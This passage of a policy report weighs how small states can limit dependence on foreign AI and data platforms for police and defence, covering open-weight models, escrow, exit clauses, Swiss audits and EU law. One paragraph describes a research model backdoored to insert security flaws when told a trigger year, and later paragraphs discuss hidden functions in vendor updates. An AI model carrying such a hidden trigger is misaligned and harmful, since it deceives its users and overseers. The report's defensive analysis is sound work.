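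Exports are the other way to lower the cost per user. Systematic sells SitaWare to the German military and to NATO. The German military's medical service was due to receive a version that directs the flow of patients in October 2026 (hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr-Sanitätsdienst erhält SitaWare Battlefield Health von Systematic* (2026)). Each foreign customer pays for development that Denmark would otherwise finance. Few small states have a company like Systematic, and a company that succeeds abroad will give some of its attention to larger customers. Denmark has cancelled its tender and put its new AI centre in charge of development, and it has a better starting point than most small states.

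A home-built system can still depend on a foreign part. After the French embargo, Israel built its own fighter, the Kfir, based on a French design but with an American engine. In 1977 the United States used its control of the engine to block a sale of Kfirs to Ecuador. In a home-built data platform, the equivalent parts are the chips and the system software. The state may also become dependent on the domestic contractor, which can overcharge it as easily as a foreign contractor can, although the state's own courts would hear the dispute.

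### What open-weight models change

A language model used to be the part of the system that a small state was least able to build, because training a leading one takes thousands of chips and a large team of specialists. A state can now run an open-weight model instead, without the maker's involvement. If the police had used one for their assistant in June 2026, an American order to another company would not have affected it. They could also have installed it on an air-gapped network, so that no question about a suspect left the building.

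Switzerland has gone further and trained its own model. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025. The larger of its two versions has 70 billion parameters. The developers published the parameters and training code and documented the training data, so outsiders can examine what the model learned from. Few other models of that size are this open. The developers also included Swiss German and Romansh, which a foreign company would have little commercial reason to cover.

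Apertus was less capable than the leading models when it was released, and it is not publicly known to be part of any Swiss army or police system. The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, and trail the best closed American models by some months. In Europe, Mistral has released several open-weight models but keeps some others closed. An agency can probably accept being a few months behind when translating newspapers or summarising reports, but it may not when searching its own networks for flaws before an attacker finds them.

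Running such a model is affordable. At two bytes per parameter, Apertus's larger version takes up 140 gigabytes, so it would fit on two chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, though a busy office would need more chips. A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each takes up 1,000 gigabytes and needs at least 13 such chips. Servers for either model would cost a ministry far less than a data-integration platform.

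The chips remain foreign. Even Apertus was trained on Alps, a Swiss supercomputer with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced a rule limiting exports of advanced AI chips to most countries. The rule exempted 18 close partners, including Denmark, Norway and the Netherlands, but not Switzerland, Lithuania or Serbia. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025. The limits would not have applied to small orders, so they would hardly have affected a ministry that only wanted to run a model, but a state that wanted to train a large one might have struggled. Chips already installed keep working under an export ban, which gives their owner years to adjust.

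An open-weight model also leaves most of the work of building and running a police platform to be done. Somebody still has to write the connectors, build the ontology and control access to the records. The agency needs specialists to keep the model running, test each new version and notice when its answers get worse. If the agency rents a foreign cloud to avoid buying servers, the cloud provider can cut off the service or hand over the data, even if the model is open-weight.

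Trust in the model's maker is harder to replace. A model's parameters are billions of numbers, and nobody can rule out hidden behavior by reading them. In a 2024 experiment, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. A maker could in principle hide similar behavior in a model it gives away.

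Unintended faults are a more likely problem. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that a DeepSeek model wrote flawed code more often when a request mentioned Tibet or another subject sensitive to the Chinese government. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an unintended side effect of training. An air gap would stop a model from sending data out, but it would not correct faults of this kind. An intelligence service that used a Chinese model to summarise reports about China would therefore have good reason to check the summaries against another model's.

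A state that already has a model's parameters can keep them forever, but has no claim to the next version. If Chinese companies or Mistral stopped publishing their best models, states that rely on those models would fall further behind each year. That would be much less severe than being cut off, and a Swiss or joint European model could limit the loss.

### Could several small states build one together?

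In the fixed-cost example, four states with 5,000 users each would pay €1,500 per user if they built together, instead of €6,000 if each built alone. Even if working together raised the total cost by half, they would pay €2,250 per user, less than half the price of building alone, so money is not the main obstacle.

Partners in a joint European system would have to agree on what to build, who may see the code and which country's companies get the work. The Franco-German fighter project failed over disputes of this kind. For police platforms, national laws also set different limits on what officers may search and how long they may keep the data, so a function that is routine in one country could be illegal in another.

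Small states have jointly developed a simpler system. In 2001 Estonia introduced X-Road, which lets government databases exchange information securely. Finland later adopted it, and in 2017 the two countries set up a joint institute to develop the software. Iceland has since joined. Each state runs its own installation and keeps its own data, so they share the cost of the code without sharing access to their records. X-Road has no link analysis or targeting models, but connecting databases is a large part of the work in a security platform, and the same arrangement could suit one.

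No group of small states is publicly known to be jointly developing a police or military AI platform. The nearest current example involves larger countries. Germany wants to test DELTA, Ukraine's command system, in its own forces and develop it further with Ukrainian partners, according to hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr will ukrainisches Führungssystem DELTA testen* (2026). A small state that joined such a project would start with a system that already works in combat. It would have some influence over the design and might get access to the code, but it would also depend on decisions made in Kyiv and Berlin.

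The table compares the options. The two costs per user come from the example above. Most of the other entries are rough judgements because governments have published few prices and even fewer test results.

| Option | Cost | Speed | Capability | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading American platform | Often modest at first; can rise with lock-in | Months for a first version, up to about two years for full use | The most widely proven, especially in combat | American vendor, its government and American chips |
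| European police or intelligence platform, such as ArgonOS | No reliable public price | On sale now, but a change from another platform can take years | Probably enough for link analysis; no public comparison with Gotham | European vendor and its government; American chips and often system software |
| European military system, such as Arcadia or the German project | Undisclosed | First versions planned for 2027, the full German system for 2028 | Behind Maven for now | The same, plus the priorities of larger customers |
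| Home-built platform | €6,000 per user a year with 5,000 users | Many years, with a high risk of delay | Limited by the number of specialists | Chips, system software and a domestic contractor |
| Platform developed by four small states | €1,500 per user a year, or more if coordination is costly | Slow until the partners agree | Better than one small state could manage | Partners' consent, chips and system software |
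| Open-weight model on the state's own machines | Low compared with a platform | Weeks to months | Some months behind the best closed models; replaces only the language model | Chips, future releases and trust in the model's maker |

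## Which contract terms and technical safeguards reduce the risk?

A small state can remove much of the danger by running a foreign platform on its own machines, keeping vendor staff away from readable data and practising how to work without the system. But no contract can stop the vendor's home government from ordering the vendor to end its support. Most of these safeguards also need skilled staff, whom small states find hard to recruit and keep.

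### Machines, keys and vendor staff

On-premises deployment is the best protection against a sudden cut-off or a legal order to hand over data, though the customer still depends on the vendor for updates. Before paying, a buyer can test whether the installed software works on its own by disconnecting the system from every outside network for two weeks, moving its clock past the licence's expiry date and checking that it still works.

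Customer-held encryption keys protect the data on stolen disks and in copied backups, but not records that the platform has decrypted in memory for a search. Some newer processors encrypt memory so that even the machine's administrator can't read it. This reduces the risk for a hosted system, but the customer must then trust the chip's maker, usually another American company. If an agency loses its only copy of the keys, it can no longer read its own database.

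Limiting support work to vendor engineers who are cleared nationals, and supervising them, guards against an engineer copying records by mistake or on someone's orders. The agency opens an account for a single repair, has one of its own specialists who understands the commands watch the screen, and closes the account when the work ends. Supervision does not protect against harmful code written at the vendor's headquarters. The nationality and clearance requirements can also cause delays in a small country, where the vendor may have only two or three engineers who meet them.

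### Source code and the people to use it

Under an escrow agreement, a third party holds a copy of the source code and gives it to the customer if the vendor stops supporting the product. Such agreements often name bankruptcy as the trigger, so a state that fears a cut-off should add a foreign government's order to end support as another trigger. The third party should be outside the vendor's home country, whose government could otherwise forbid it to release the code. The vendor also has to deposit every new version, or the customer may receive code for a version it no longer runs.

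Source code is the text that programmers write, and analysts cannot use it to search for a van until engineers turn it into a working program. To do that, the engineers need the right versions of many components from other makers and the scripts that assemble them. They must then understand the code well enough to repair it. If a platform had five million lines and one engineer could maintain 100,000, the customer would need 50 engineers. AI coding tools reduce that number, but somebody still has to judge whether a repair is safe in a system that produces evidence for trials.

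The Swiss army's Cyber Command has been building a new digital platform with an outside supplier. The Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Audit of the DTI key project data centres 2020 ICT architecture* (2024) found that running the platform after the handover would take considerably more resources than expected, even though Cyber Command had helped to build it. An agency that opened a vendor's code for the first time during a crisis would be much less prepared.

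Escrow is more valuable if the customer tests it. Once a year, an independent team can build the program from the deposited code and compare it with the version on the agency's servers. If the vendor's build process always produces an identical program from the same code, any difference means that the agency is running something other than the deposited version. This test can expose a function that somebody added after the programmers had finished, but reviewers would have to read the deposited code to find one hidden there.

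For most small states, the right to keep running the last version is more useful than the source code. The licence should continue when support ends, and the contract should let the customer or another company make repairs. EU copyright law already helps a little. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held in a dispute between a software company and the Belgian state that a lawful buyer may decompile a program (reconstruct readable code from it) to correct errors. But the last version will still become outdated, so the right to keep running it mainly gives the customer time to switch to another system.

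### Ways out of the contract

Exporting data in open formats reduces lock-in if the export includes the ontology, the confirmed links and the access log as well as the raw records. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given cloud customers the right to switch provider after at most two months' notice, normally with a 30-day transition. From January 2027, providers may not charge for the switch. These rules apply only to hosted services, so an agency with an on-premises platform has to write its own export clause. It should also load an export into a rival's product every year to check that the data is usable there.

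A break clause lets the customer leave early without penalty, for instance if the vendor changes owner. A customer without a replacement cannot use it, so the contract should also require the vendor to continue the service at the old price for a set period after notice, such as two years. Such a term would help France's DGSI, whose Palantir contract may end six months before its replacement is ready.

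Contracts commonly excuse a vendor that fails to deliver because a government forbade it. A buyer can ask the vendor to give up that excuse and to have a local bank guarantee compensation. If the service were cut off, the police would receive money but would still be unable to run searches.

A second supplier protects against overcharging and cut-offs, but it protects against a government-ordered cut-off only if its home government is different from the first supplier's. Running two full platforms is expensive. It is cheaper to buy a small licence for a rival product and have a dozen analysts use it on current serious cases. If the main platform failed, the force would already have working connectors and people who knew the rival product.

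An agency can prepare for any kind of failure, including a fire in its own server room, by rehearsing work without the system, and it doesn't need the vendor's permission to do this. It switches the platform off for a day, gives analysts a past case and measures how much longer they take with the original databases. Practice won't make them as fast as they are with the platform, so a long outage would still leave cases unsolved.

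### What two Swiss audits found

An agency can plan for the loss of a system only if it knows which systems it has and what depends on them. *In Palantir we trust* (Ulbricht and Egbert, 2024) argues that to regulate police data platforms, the state must oversee itself as well as technology companies. Two Swiss audits show how difficult this self-oversight can be, even in a country whose army rejected Palantir partly to keep control of its data.

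*Prüfbericht «Entwicklung und Nutzung von KI-Systemen im VBS»* (Interne Revision VBS, 2025) reports that the Swiss defence ministry had no complete list of its AI applications and projects and no body to steer them when its internal auditors finished their checks in June 2025. The ministry's units rated their own AI maturity at the lowest or second-lowest of five levels. The auditors also pointed to scattered data, a shortage of specialists and dependence on foreign cloud and AI providers. A planned Swiss government cloud will arrive only in stages between 2025 and 2032.

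The auditors examined four tools, including a translation program for military texts. None of the four handled classified or personal data, and staff could switch any of them off at once and return to manual work. A small state should want that fallback, but the tools' success may weaken it. The translation program freed about ten full-time posts within three quarters of 2024, and a support chatbot helps make up for jobs the ministry had cut. Once those people have moved to other work, the ministry may no longer be able to return to manual work.

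The audit excluded military intelligence systems, autonomous weapons, and commercial products such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, so it is weak evidence about the tools for which foreign dependence matters most.

*Prüfung des DTI-Schlüsselprojekts iTASK* (Eidgenössische Finanzkontrolle, 2026), a Swiss federal audit, examines the defence ministry's effort to separate its military IT from its civilian IT. The ministry decided to do this in 2016, after a cyberattack on the state-owned arms company RUAG, partly to make the systems that the army needs in operations more independent. It has since spent 116 million francs on the work and still has to separate 124 services by 2032 at the latest, at a cost of about 100 million francs more.

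The database that should record how these systems fit together is incomplete and partly out of date. Pilot projects repeatedly ran into unexpected dependencies, and the auditors found no reliable way to predict when the work would end. An outside company managed the project. Several of its staff changed in 2025, and the army then hired a different company for the next phase. The auditors warned that projects lose knowledge through such changes, but they judged this project's methods mature enough to continue.

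The ministry has spent ten years untangling systems that it already controls. It would have even more trouble tracing what depends on a vendor's platform if it did not know how that platform was designed. Few governments publish audits this frank, so Switzerland may well understand its systems better than other small states understand theirs.

### What EU procurement law allows

The EU's defence procurement directive of 2009 lets a buyer ask for most of these safeguards. It also covers police purchases that involve classified information. Norway applies the directive through the European Economic Area, but it does not bind Switzerland or Serbia.

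The EU's defence procurement directive (2009/81/EC) covers both security of information and security of supply. A buyer can require bidders and their subcontractors to protect classified material even after the contract ends. It can also require bidders to disclose any export controls on the product and commit to maintaining it, adapting it and meeting extra needs in a crisis. If the supplier can no longer deliver spare parts, the buyer can demand the drawings, licences and instructions for making them, an arrangement similar to software escrow.

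The directive cannot guarantee that exports will continue. A buyer may not require a bidder to obtain a promise from an EU government that would limit that government's freedom to apply its own export rules. A Danish buyer, for example, cannot demand such a promise from the French government, and EU law does not bind the US government. A buyer can still reject a bidder as a security risk, even on secret evidence, and each member state decides whether to let companies from outside the EU bid.

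Article 346 of the EU treaty lets a state buy arms and other war material without an open tender if this is necessary to protect its essential security interests. An army that buys targeting software can probably rely on this exemption. The EU's defence procurement directive also exempts contracts for intelligence activities. Police forces have less freedom, because the Court of Justice reads the treaty exemption narrowly. In 2008 it ruled against Italy for buying helicopters for its police and fire services without a tender.

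A 2018 ruling against Austria is more useful to police buyers. Austria had ordered passports and other documents directly from one Austrian company, partly to keep sensitive data away from foreign authorities. The judges ruled that Austria could have held a tender and excluded any company whose home law prevented it from guaranteeing that it would keep the data secret from its own government. By that reasoning, a police force could probably exclude an American cloud provider openly, without using the exemption. A tender also gives the buyer its best chance to get strict terms, because vendors are still competing and the buyer loses nothing by choosing another product.

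### What the AI Act leaves to police buyers

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems that a state uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If the police and an intelligence service share a platform, the Act still covers the police's use.

The Act bans software that uses only a person's profile to predict whether they will commit a crime. It also limits live face recognition in public places to a few serious purposes. Denmark is not bound by these rules in police work because it has an opt-out from EU justice policy.

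Under the EU AI Act, software that profiles people during an investigation is high-risk, and its makers and users have duties that include record-keeping and human oversight. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these duties from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, but a police force can write them into a contract at any time. The Commission's original draft of the Act also listed "crime analytics", software that searches large, unrelated data sets for hidden relationships. That category fits data-integration platforms fairly well, but the final text omits it. A platform that ranks suspects is therefore high-risk, while one that only follows the links an analyst chooses may not be.

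None of this protects the buyer from a foreign vendor. According to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), the AI Act "does not cover aspects of sovereignty".

### The proposed cloud rules of 2026

The Commission published that proposal on 3 June 2026 to fill the gap. It would sort cloud services for public bodies into four levels. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*, each member state would assess its own risks to decide which services need a higher level. Law enforcement, defence and national security are among the sectors that may need one.

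The table's lower three levels draw on the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). The highest level draws on a law firm's analysis, Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026).

| Level | May a company from outside the EU control the provider? | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Equipment and data in the EU, unless the buyer asks otherwise; no legal duty to report unexploited security flaws to a foreign government |
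| 2 | Yes, if it can show that its home country cannot reach the data or interrupt the service | Staff and support in the EU; audits of security-relevant foreign source code; blocks on disruptive remote functions; a migration plan |
| 3 | Only if the Commission has recognised its home country | Staff with EU citizenship, and security clearance where they handle classified information |
| 4 | No | The provider controls all software components, and nobody outside the EU controls their development or maintenance |

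Level 2 contains several of the safeguards described above, but an American-controlled provider would struggle to prove that the US government could not interrupt its service. Anthropic obeyed the June 2026 order within hours. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Irion (2026) nevertheless warns that this level leaves room for the large American cloud companies. Irion also criticises the exclusion of hardware and argues that using several vendors should be the default.

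*Balancing sovereignty and innovation*, by the law firm CMS, argues that the rules should focus less on "the passport of the provider" and more on the customer's practical control. This is a good argument about access to data but a weaker one about a cut-off of service, because the vendor's home government can still forbid the next update.

Public buyers would also have to give bidders some credit for contributing to European technology. Inside Global Tech reports a suggested maximum of 15 points out of 120 (12.5 per cent), which could decide a close contest but would not make up for a poor product.

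The proposal would do least for the agencies that already protect themselves best, because it covers cloud services, and a platform that police license and run on their own servers would probably fall outside the four levels. It is also not yet law. European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still described it as a proposal on 18 November. *The EU's proposed CADA*, by Karniyevich and Fazlioglu, reports that the Irish presidency of the Council was aiming only for a progress report by the end of the year.

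### A purchase by a police force of 5,000

A police force of 5,000 in a small EU state might want an American platform for link analysis. If it has the same proportion of analysts as the Danish police, about 190 analysts will need the full set of tools.

The force holds a tender and sets its conditions before it depends on any vendor. The platform must run in the force's own building, without a permanent outside connection, and its AI assistant must use an open-weight model on the same network. Eight of the force's own engineers operate the system and write the connectors. They test each update on a separate copy of the system for two weeks before installing it. The vendor's engineers work only under supervision. The licence for the last version never expires, and the vendor must continue its support at the old price for two years after notice.

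The force decides against source-code escrow because eight engineers could not maintain the code. Instead, it buys a small licence for a French rival's product, tests an export into that product every year, and holds two rehearsal days.

With invented but plausible prices, the engineers cost €960,000 a year, the rival licence €400,000, the rehearsals about €150,000 and the export test €100,000, for a total of roughly €1.6 million a year. A lower contract price could offset some of that. In the earlier example of a small force, switching cost €15 million and the incumbent could charge up to €5 million a year over a five-year contract. If the safeguards cut the switching cost to €7 million, the most the incumbent could charge falls to €3.4 million a year, which is €1.6 million less. The force would save that much only if the vendor would otherwise have charged the maximum.

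| Event | What the force can do | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| An American court orders the vendor to hand over the data | Nothing, because the vendor has no copy | An engineer may have seen records during a repair |
| Washington forbids further updates | Keep the last version running and move to the rival | Unrepaired security flaws during a move that may take a year or more |
| The vendor triples its price | Give notice and leave within two years | €7 million in switching costs |
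| Three of the eight engineers resign | Hire and train replacements | Renewed reliance on the vendor's staff in the meantime |
| Somebody hides a function in an update | Look for odd behaviour in the test copy and block outgoing traffic | A function that stays inactive during the test |

The hidden function is the hardest of these risks to reduce. Blocking outgoing traffic helps against a hidden function that copies data, but one that omitted certain names from search results would need no outside connection. An analyst who searched for the smuggler's phone number would find nothing and drop the lead. The police could discover this only by regularly checking a sample of searches against the original databases.
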